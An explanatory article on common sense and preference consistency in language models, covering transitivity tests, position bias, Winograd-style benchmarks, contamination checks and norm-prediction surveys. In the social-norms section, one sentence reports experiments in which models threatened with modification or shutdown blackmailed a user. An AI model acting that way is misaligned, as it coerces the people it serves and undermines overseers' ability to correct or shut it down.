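# Common sense and stable preferences in language models trained to predict text

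## Next-word prediction, common sense and what counts as a preference

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Developers train one by passing a huge collection of books, articles, code and web pages through a neural network and adjusting the network to give more probability to the text that actually came next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. A model's knowledge of ordinary life, such as what happens in kitchens or at funerals, comes from training rather than from facts entered by hand. Researchers have spent years testing how much of this knowledge models have. They have also begun to offer models choices between gambles or between states of the world, and to check whether the answers are consistent enough to count as preferences.

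### From the next token to everyday knowledge

Language models predict text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of a moisturizer review that breaks off at "the difference is night and". Almost any English reader would supply "day", and a trained model also assigns that word most of the probability.

That takes only familiarity with an idiom. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't", the likely next word is "break", and a network that predicts it has registered, in some form, what usually happens to dropped glasses. Similarly, a complaint to a landlord is easier to continue for a predictor that keeps track of what the writer knows and wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues more generally that next-word prediction sometimes leads a model to infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs,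 desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Those qualifications matter because training rewards knowledge of people only where it helps predict the next token, and a shortcut that yields the same predictions earns the same reward.

A base model has had only this training. When given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example dialogues, human ratings or automatic rewards. A conversational model is a post-trained model that answers directly, while a reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps first. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model can simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.

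Most published tests of common sense and preference use conversational or reasoning models, because these are the models people use and base models handle test formats badly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three base models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In every set of questions, each model gave the first-listed option at least 94.9 percent of the time, and often 100 percent. The researchers did not treat these answers as preferences, because the models had not been taught to reply with an option number. Another method is to turn the question into an unfinished sentence. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the probability that a base model gives to a particular animal after a prompt such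 as "My favorite animal is the". This avoids the unfamiliar format, but the probability is a prediction of how some writer would finish the sentence, and a base model may have no "favorite" beyond that prediction.

Results from an assistant do not necessarily hold for its base model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of several open models on conflicts between a cultural norm and an individual's wishes. Post-training moved Llama, and more mildly Qwen, toward allowing the individual's wishes, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norm. Because the shifts go in both directions, no standard correction can convert an assistant's score into its base model's score.

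### Why common sense looked out of reach

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of things and people that most adults share and rarely state. There is so much of it that attempts to type it into computers by hand failed. The best known of these was the Cyc project, whose system at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in its database were famous.

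Learning common sense from text runs into a different obstacle, which is that how often people write about something doesn't match how often it happens. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted words in roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. A learner that took frequency in text for frequency in the world would conclude that murder is more common than breathing. Similarly, their extraction program extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. They called the mismatch reporting bias and attributed it to a norm of conversation, that speakers leave out what the listener already knows, such as that a man has two legs.

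Gordon and Van Durme also saw a way around this problem, because writers reveal their background assumptions while discussing other things. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and the sentence about the unbroken glass shows what its writer expected. A program that extracts only explicit claims misses most of these assumptions. Training a model to predict the next token favors learning them, because they help it predict the "but" and the "didn't".

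It was unclear whether real models do so until they became large. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested this with colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. For 198 objects with a single typical colour, counting colour words in books gave the right answer 43.9 percent of the time, and earlier small models did no better. GPT-3 reached 82.3 percent and PaLM 80.8 percent when given five solved examples before the question. As the models grew, their answers came to agree more with human judgments than with the book counts. GPT-3 and PaLM were base models, so this ability came from learning to predict text, not from any later training.

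Colour is a narrow test, and the result depended heavily on the prompt, since PaLM scored only 53 percent without the five examples. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that reporting bias still limits models trained on captioned images, and that more data and larger networks alone did not improve the kinds of reasoning it affects, though this might change at much larger scales.

### What a choice must satisfy

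Knowing what people usually do is different from having a preference, which here means a disposition to choose one option over another that persists when irrelevant details change. Decision theorists start from two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any options x and y, the chooser prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When both hold over a finite set of options, the options form a ranking, and each can be assigned a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function.

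Invariance is the condition that causes the most trouble for language models. It requires the choice to depend on the options themselves, not on their wording, order or letter labels. Describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss should not change the choice, though with people it often does.

The usual argument for requiring preferences to be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to move to an option it prefers. It starts with A.

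1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. The chooser prefers C to A and accepts.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and a dollar. The chooser accepts again.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a dollar. The chooser accepts, holds A once more and is three dollars poorer.

The trader can now repeat the cycle. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could use a cycle in a model's choices to drain money from the person the model trades for. The standard reply from philosophers is that a chooser who foresees the whole series of offers can refuse the first one. This reply helps a language model less than it helps a person, because a model that handles each offer in a fresh session has no record of the earlier ones.

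Models also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a demanding definition, which requires that if x beats y in at least half of the tries and y beats z in at least half, then x beats z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. For example, if x beats y 70 percent of the time and y beats z 60 percent of the time, x must beat z at least 70 percent of the time. A random utility model, in which each option has one underlying value plus random noise, always meets this requirement if the noise for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution.

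Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare jokes, victims in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording, showed every pair in both orders and randomised the labels, but every model still violated transitivity significantly on every task. Some violations were cycles. When choosing whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But a model can break the strict rule without a cycle. If it picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 80 percent, it breaks the rule but still ranks A first and C last, so a trader could not exploit it for money. Violations also appeared for city populations, which have a true order, so some of what looks like incoherent preference is probably error in comparing things.

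Buchanan and Foster found more consistent choices on an easier task. They offered twelve post-trained models, all answering without a reasoning stage, pairs of investment portfolios described only by expected return and risk. They then took trios in which a model preferred A to B and B to C, and scored how often it also preferred A to C. Random choices would score 0.5. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, contradicting its first two choices in about one trio in seven. With only two numbers per portfolio, any steady rule for trading return against risk produces a ranking, so these scores are evidence of a steady rule for choosing portfolios but of little beyond that.

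Most of the models did poorly on invariance. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased chooser would answer "A" and "B" equally often. Buchanan and Foster scored this from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (an even split), and nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. They see no economic harm in this bias, since either letter delivers the same portfolio. That is true for identical options, but the letter could decide the outcome when the options are merely close.

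### Reading choices from a model

Experimenters usually pose a forced choice: two options, labelled A and B, and an instruction to reply with one letter. They can then read the choice in two ways. If the model's internals are open, they look at its scores for each possible next token, known as logits, and convert them into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $u_i$,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

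where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the output is. One pass through the network gives the exact probability of "A". It also shows how much probability falls outside the menu altogether, about a quarter in the case of Llama 3.1 70B in Buchanan and Foster's test. They treat this leakage as a failure of completeness. It is a rather thin measure of it, because a chooser with no view at all can still put out a letter.

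When a company hides a model's logits, researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used ten samples per prompt for most of its experiments, all on chat models. With ten samples and a true rate of 50 percent, the observed share will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. A reasoning model's first token gives little information about its answer, so researchers have to let the model finish reasoning before reading the answer.

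Careful studies ask each question twice, with the options swapped, because models can have position bias, a tendency to pick an option for its place in the list or its label. A model that always answers "A" chooses x every time when x is option A and never when y is option A. Averaged over both orders, it chooses x 50 percent of the time and looks exactly indifferent between x and y.

Mazeika and colleagues think that a model that always answers "A" is often expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. They also report that averaging over the two orders makes fitted utilities predict new choices considerably better. The example shows that GPT-4o stops defaulting to "A" once the options differ enough in value, but it does not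 establish strict indifference. A chooser who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car, whereas one who cannot rank the two might still be unable to rank them at $3,100. The three amounts tested are too far apart to distinguish these cases.

Averaging the two orders can also hide a real leaning. If x leads y by 1 logit, a model with no position habit chooses x 73 percent of the time. If the model also has a habit worth 4 logits in favour of the letter A, it chooses x 99 percent of the time when x is option A and 5 percent of the time when x is option B. The average is 52 percent, close to an even split. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by working on the logits. They take the gap between A and B in each order, here 5 and 3, and halve the difference. This recovers the original 1 if the habit adds the same amount in both orders. Someone with only ten samples from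 each order would, more often than not, see twenty As and could not recover the leaning from them.

The size of the position bias depends on the model and the task. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models choose between two texts, the rate of picking the first one ranges from 0.109 to 0.923 across 27 runs. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer of exam questions through positions A to D. Accuracy varied by as much as 57 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 2 to 8 points for GPT-5.2, and it barely changed for models with extended reasoning. However, these were factual questions, where knowing the right answer helps counteract the bias. A choice between two options of similar value has no right answer, so the low figures for large models may not apply to preferences.

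Researchers still disagree about whether the bias is toward an option's letter or its position in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the dispute and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a company's interface returns only text. The dispute hardly matters with two options, because if A is always listed first, swapping the contents of A and B balances both letter and position.

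### The human standard

People do not fully pass these tests either. Survey researchers find that respondents tend to choose early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose from randomly ordered lists, and the people favoured early positions far more than most of the models did.

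Many psychologists explain such findings by saying that people often have no stored ranking and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. In preference reversal, a well-known case, the same person chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, then sets a higher selling price on the unlikely one. If having preferences required perfect consistency, hardly anyone would have them. A more reasonable test is to ask models and people the same questions and check whether a model's choices stay the same after reordering and rewording when the options clearly differ in value, since human choices are mostly stable in those cases.

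## Practical knowledge: pronoun puzzles and everyday questions

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to rely on what they know about objects and containers. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test for machines. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first such pair.

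*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for writing a Winograd schema. The rules exclude "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic" because women cannot be carcinogenic, so the meaning of the word gives the answer away. They also exclude "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Some schemas are about people instead of objects. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's education, but Charlie acts as if he hadn't. The pronoun "he" then refers to Bob if the next description is "hurt" and to Charlie if it is "ungrateful."

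The examiner shows only one sentence of each pair, picked at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, is right half the time. People score about 95 percent. The only contest, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems drawn mostly from published writing. The best of six programs scored 58 percent.

### Scoring a model without asking it anything

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, avoided the trouble that base models have with multiple-choice questions by never putting a question to the model. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, which gives two complete sentences:

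- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too large.

The model assigns a probability to each word in turn, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The candidate that produces the more probable text counts as the model's answer.

Trinh and Le tried two versions. Full scoring uses the probability of the entire sentence. Partial scoring uses only the words after the candidate. If the pronoun is word $k$ of $n$ and the candidate is $c$, the partial score is

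$$S(c) = P(w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c)$$

In a made-up example, a model assigns "is" a probability of 0.3 and "too" a probability of 0.2 with either candidate. It assigns "large" a probability of 0.1 after "the trophy is too" but only 0.02 after "the suitcase is too". The partial scores are 0.006 for the trophy and 0.0012 for the suitcase. The trophy's score is five times higher, and the whole difference comes from the word "large".

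Partial scoring usually did better than full scoring, which also counts how probable the candidate itself is right after "because". That probability is calculated before the word that determines the answer appears, and including it often led to the wrong choice.

Trinh and Le's models were all base models. The best single model, trained on general text, got 56.4 percent of 273 schema sentences right, and ten models combined got 61.5 percent. Adding four more, trained on web documents that shared many phrases with the test questions, raised the combined score to 63.7 percent. The previous best was 52.8 percent. The models still scored far below people, but they seemed to respond to the word that determines the answer. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that changes between the two versions of a sentence was one of the two words whose probability differed most between the candidate answers.

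### From near chance to near human

Scores then rose quickly. Kocijan and different co-workers reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another team had reached 90.1 percent by November. Both teams had trained their models further on pronoun puzzles (fine-tuning), so neither result shows how much a model learns from ordinary text alone.

GPT-3 is better evidence for that, because it was a base model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives its scores on the original schemas and on three newer tests. WinoGrande is a much larger set of crowd-written pronoun puzzles. In HellaSwag, the model picks the real continuation of a video caption or how-to article from four options. PIQA gives a practical goal and two proposed methods, only one of which would work. The scores below are percentages correct, and GPT-3 saw some solved examples before each question.

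| Test | Guessing | People | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 | GPT-3, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 50 | about 95 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 94.0 | 84.6 | 77.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 79.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | above 90 | 79.4 | 82.8 |

Without the solved examples, GPT-3's score fell to 70.2 percent on WinoGrande but dropped by about two points or less on the other tests. So the model already had most of this ability before it was given any examples.

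*WinoWhat* (2025) collects later WinoGrande scores: 66.6 percent for Pythia 12B, 80.2 for the largest Llama 2, 83.7 for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5 for GPT-4. Pythia is a base model, and developers usually report WinoGrande scores for the base versions of Llama and Gemma too. GPT-4 is from 2023, several generations ago.

GPT-3 beat every earlier model on PIQA, but its developers noticed informally that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. One difference is that PIQA supplies the correct answer, and the model only has to rate it above a wrong one.

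### Cues in the test items

The main objection to these scores is that models can often find the answer without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, concluded that he was right.

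Some of the original schemas can be solved by word association, which the rules were meant to prevent. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to identify "it" as the roof. Reviewers later found 37 such sentences among the 273.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for cues that people might miss. They deleted the two candidates, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could solve. RoBERTa, a 2019 model they had fine-tuned on WinoGrande, still picked the right candidate 60.7 percent of the time. When they kept only the clause with the pronoun, it scored 64.9 percent. On WinoGrande's own sentences, both figures were about 53 percent, close to what guessing would give.

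They also gave a point only when the model got both sentences of a pair right. Under this rule, RoBERTa's score on the original schemas fell from 89.7 to 79.4 percent, while random guessing would score 25. This is the largest drop possible, and it happens only when every error falls in a different pair. So in about a fifth of the pairs, RoBERTa chose the same object both times, as if changing a word such as "large" to "small" made no difference.

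Elazar and colleagues also tested three kinds of model without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, blanked out the deciding word and compared the probabilities of the two possible words, such as "large" and "small". Every model performed at chance under pair scoring, and they concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from fine-tuning.

This is a serious result for those models, but it doesn't apply to GPT-3. GPT-3 got 70.2 percent of single sentences right on WinoGrande with no solved examples, which means it must get at least 40 percent of pairs right, however its errors are distributed. About a third of WinoGrande's questions are missing their paired question, so the 40 percent figure is only a guide, but it is well above 25 percent.

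### Filtering the items

Test makers responded by removing items that models could answer from superficial cues. HellaSwag followed an earlier test, SWAG, on which a fine-tuned model, BERT, had scored 86.7 percent, about the same as people. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT still scored 74.8 percent when they showed it only the four endings without the beginning of the story, and 60.4 percent when they also shuffled the words in each ending. A weak language model had written SWAG's wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise that model's style.

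For HellaSwag they used a better generator and filtered its output in rounds:

1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each story.
2. BERT trains on part of the collection to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. The researchers replace the generated endings that BERT spots easily in the remaining part.
4. They divide the collection afresh and repeat. BERT's accuracy drops over the rounds, and they stop when it levels off.

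Human workers then threw out generated endings that seemed realistic. On the finished test people scored 95.6 percent and fine-tuned BERT 47.3 percent.

Some of that gap was by design, because the filter kept whatever fooled BERT. But models not used in the filtering did even worse. A year later, GPT-3 reached 79 percent without fine-tuning. Much of the gain probably comes from knowledge, though a stronger model may also assign low probability to clumsy machine-written endings because of their style.

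*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) filtered pronoun puzzles differently. The researchers used RoBERTa to turn each puzzle into a list of numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the lists. A puzzle became a candidate for deletion if the classifiers guessed its answer at least three quarters of the time, and the researchers removed up to 500 candidates per round. This reduced the set from about 47,000 puzzles to 12,282. The best fine-tuned model scored 79.1 percent on the remaining puzzles, compared with 90.1 percent on the original schemas.

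The filter may have removed more than superficial cues. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting or dull. "Them" means the balls if the word is "exciting" and the blocks if it is "dull". Sakaguchi and colleagues object that the positive word goes with the thing the monkey likes, but a person would solve the sentence in much the same way. Kocijan and colleagues add that many WinoGrande puzzles are flawed and don't meet Levesque's rules.

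### Answers in the training data

A model may also have seen the test before. GPT-3's developers searched its training text for runs of 13 words that matched test items, then scored the model again on the items with no match. They flagged 45 percent of the Winograd items and confirmed that 132 schemas were in the training data, in a different format. GPT-3's score was 2.6 percent lower on the unmatched items. Because the drop was so small, memorisation probably doesn't account for most of its score of about 88 percent.

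For PIQA they flagged 29 percent of the items, and the score on the remaining, clean items was three points lower. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar drop. They therefore suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, but could not prove it. This is a general weakness of the method, since the clean items may differ in difficulty from the flagged ones.

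*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes the same kind of check on another large model. On PIQA, the model's score was again more than 1 percent lower on clean items. On WinoGrande, 1,265 of 1,267 questions had no match in the training text, so copying cannot explain the scores there. But these checks detect only exact wording, so they would miss paraphrased test items.

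### Humanity's First Exam

The older tests count one answer per item, which gives little evidence of whether a model would answer the same kind of question correctly another time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests this with 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four separate tries, for 16 correct answers in all.

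They gave the exam to 18 models from leading developers, all built for users rather than base models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8 percent of families on average. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100 percent, so their failures come from inconsistency, not from questions they can never answer.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on a single try and passed 92.4 percent of families. If its errors were spread at random, it would pass only about 70 percent of families, because 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families, and on most families it is right every time. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent of families, and the weakest model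 passed 18.6 percent.

Human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models' 96 to 98 percent. The human average isn't comparable to the family scores because those require 16 correct answers in a row, and a person would sometimes make a mistake over that many answers too.

Kelly and colleagues also screened the easy questions against models, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions in general. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models had improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release.

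*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes an exam with 228 text-only questions and 316 with an image. One image question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Mistakes of visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers, including misjudging positions or paths (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent).

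By these figures, at most 27 percent of the mistakes were on text questions, so the error rate on text was at most about half the rate on pictures. This limit applies to the 18 models combined, not necessarily to each one. Letting models reason for longer also helped much more on text than on visual perception.

The picture errors have little to do with common sense, because a model that misreads a picture may still know what the objects in it are for. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent.

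Only 16 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam are labeled "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning". Many others test arithmetic, following a formatting rule or manipulating symbols. The exam is good evidence that models can be inconsistent on simple tasks, but it provides very little evidence of how often they get everyday knowledge wrong.

It is even less clear how reliable base models are. GPT-3's scores on WinoGrande and HellaSwag are strong evidence that predicting text teaches a good deal of practical knowledge. But a model scored by sentence probability gives the same answer to the same sentence every time, so only changes of wording can test its reliability. RoBERTa ignored the deciding word in a fifth of the schema pairs, but it had already been fine-tuned, so that result may not hold for base models.

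## Social norms: predicting how 555 everyday acts are judged

Social norms are mostly unwritten standards of behavior that change from one setting to the next. Whether laughing at a job interview is inappropriate depends only on what people think, unlike whether a dropped glass breaks. The correct answer to a question about a norm is whatever the people of some group think, so researchers can find it with a survey.

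In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared such a survey with the estimates of four language models. They paired each of 37 behaviours, such as arguing, belching, flirting and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a church, a bus, a job interview and one's own room, giving 555 combinations. Few people are likely to have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, so a model usually has to combine what it has learned about the behaviour with what it has learned about the situation.

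The human ratings came from 555 people in the United States (the match with the number of acts is a coincidence), recruited online in January 2023 and balanced by gender, age, politics and education. Each person rated 50 of the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The norm for each combination is the average of its ratings, of which there were about 40.

The models got a slightly different task. The researchers told them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the act on the same scale, and to give the average rating with up to two decimals and no comment. The researchers asked five times per act and averaged the answers.

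The researchers first tested GPT-4.5, a conversational model from early 2025. Its estimates explained 89 percent of the variance in the acts' average human ratings, with a mean error of 0.68 points. All 555 participants had a larger error than the model when their own ratings were compared with the group average.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three other models. They also scored every model with its estimates rounded, because participants could only give whole numbers.

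| Model | Participants it beat (%) | Participants it beat, rounded (%) | Average error | Average error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5 | 98.7 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 explained 91 percent of the variance, more than GPT-4.5 did, but had a larger average error. This is possible because explained variance, as used here, ignores any constant shift or stretch of the scale. A model that rated every act one point too high would explain all of the variance and still be wrong by a point each time. Claude Sonnet 4 explained the least, 82 percent, perhaps partly because it often repeated a few ratings, such as 3.25 and 7.85.

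### Where the models went wrong

Participants rated reading in class 7.89 on average, and GPT-5 estimated 7.70. The other models' estimates were much too low, at 5.29 for GPT-4.5, 3.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.15 for Claude Sonnet 4. "Reading in class" can mean reading the assigned page or reading a novel while the teacher talks, and the low estimates would make sense for the novel.

Reading in church has a similar ambiguity. People rated it 6.43 and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the model took the phrase to mean being absorbed in a private book, while the participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. If so, GPT-4.5 misjudged what the phrase normally refers to, but may still judge correctly which kinds of reading are acceptable in church. GPT-5's estimate was too high, at 8.05.

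Mumbling at the movies is harder to explain as a misreading. People rated it 4.00, while all four models rated it between 1.04 and 1.92. Mumbling is usually bad manners, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to speak, and the models seem not to account for this exception. They also rated kissing at the movies too high, at 6.11 to 7.53, while people gave it 4.57. The researchers attribute this to films and fiction, where couples kiss in cinemas and nobody objects.

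The models tended to make the same mistakes. On the ten acts that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, the other three models erred in the same direction in 24 of 30 cases. Their average errors on those acts were between 1.9 and 2.7 points, compared with less than 0.9 across all 555 acts. Over the full set, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical patterns. A small part of this overlap comes from the survey. If the 40 people who rated an act were unusually strict, every model would appear too lenient on it. But the typical sampling error was only about 0.3 points, so most of the overlap must have another source, most likely that the models learned from much the same text.

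Asking several models helps less when they share the same errors. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports an example from a different task, in which models responded to headlines chosen to provoke biased answers. Simply averaging their responses could make the bias worse, because the models were too alike for their errors to cancel.

### Is it a fair contest?

The model predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions, which greatly favors the model. Suppose the average rating of an act is $m$ and one person's opinion differs from it by $d$. Even if that person knows $m$ exactly, an honest answer has an error of $|d|$. A model that guesses $m + e$ has an error of $|e|$. The model therefore scores better whenever its errors are smaller than the ordinary differences between people. In an extreme case, half of the raters say 3 and half say 7, so the average is 5. Every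 rater misses the average by 2, while a model that answers 5 has no error, even though nobody gave that rating.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They argue that a rating of appropriateness reports a shared standard more than it expresses personal taste. Someone who calls belching at a family dinner inappropriate mainly means that other people see it that way, and may not mind it personally. On this view, the participants were also estimating the consensus, and the model differed only in doing so explicitly. They cite psychological research in which people routinely try to infer others' attitudes when making social judgments.

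This is plausible for belching, but less so for acts people disagree about, such as bringing a dog to a bar. It also doesn't change the arithmetic, since participants whose opinions differed from the consensus had no reason to adjust their answers toward it. The researchers suggest asking people to predict the average too. Without that comparison, the result supports the claim that GPT-4.5 predicts the average American judgment very well, but not that it understands norms better than any American.

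The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) that the game is instead rigged in favour of humans, because what humans typically say defines the right answers. Both complaints can be true, since people benefit from belonging to the group whose opinions count and the model benefits from predicting the middle of those opinions.

A model trained on many people's writing may be especially suited to finding that middle. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it, so the model comes to resemble an average contributor. But an average leaves out how much people disagree. In *Whose Norms?*, people from five countries judged conflicts between a custom and someone's personal wishes, and they agreed least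 when judging their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice but not the spread of answers, and their correlations with human response patterns and uncertainty were at most 0.24.

Knowing a norm is also different from following it. Häggström points out that in some experiments, models threatened with modification or shutdown have blackmailed a user, and there is little doubt that they "knew" this was unacceptable. So a model's accurate estimate of how Americans rate shouting on a bus is no evidence that the model has a preference against shouting.

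### Ninety societies

All of these results concern one country, the one that English-language text covers best. A much larger survey, the Global Study of Everyday Norms, makes it possible to test others. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports its ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants answered in local languages, rating 150 acts (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

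*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared these ratings with estimates from four models. The prompt was almost the same as in the American study, except that it named one of the 90 societies. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were set to answer directly.

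Within a single society the models did well. Their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, so they mostly knew which acts people there accept and which they don't. They did far worse at telling societies apart, which the researchers measured in two ways:

- **Size of the differences.** For each act, they calculated how widely the 90 averages spread around their mean, then did the same for the model's 90 estimates. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model makes societies differ as much as they really do.
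- **Pattern of the differences.** They correlated the model's 90 estimates for an act with the 90 survey averages. A high correlation means that the model knows which societies are stricter about that act, even if it gets the size of the gaps wrong.

The last column of the table below gives a comparison with individuals like the one in the American study, averaged over the societies.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread | Correlation with the measured pattern | Respondents it beat (%) |
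|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 58 |

All four models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey. Random error in the survey averages slightly exaggerates the real differences, but correcting for it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The pattern correlations are also low. A model that moved every society halfway toward the world average would have a ratio of 0.5 and a perfect correlation, so the low correlations show a second error: for many acts, the models' predictions barely distinguished the stricter societies from the others.

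The comparison with individuals helps to settle the argument about the American study. Predicting an average gives a model a large advantage over individuals only if its estimate is roughly right. Otherwise the models would have beaten nearly everyone in every society, but GPT-5 beat 94 percent of respondents in one and 5 percent in another. The two studies used different acts, scales and kinds of participant, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. In the larger study, the models also tended to rate acts as less acceptable than people did.

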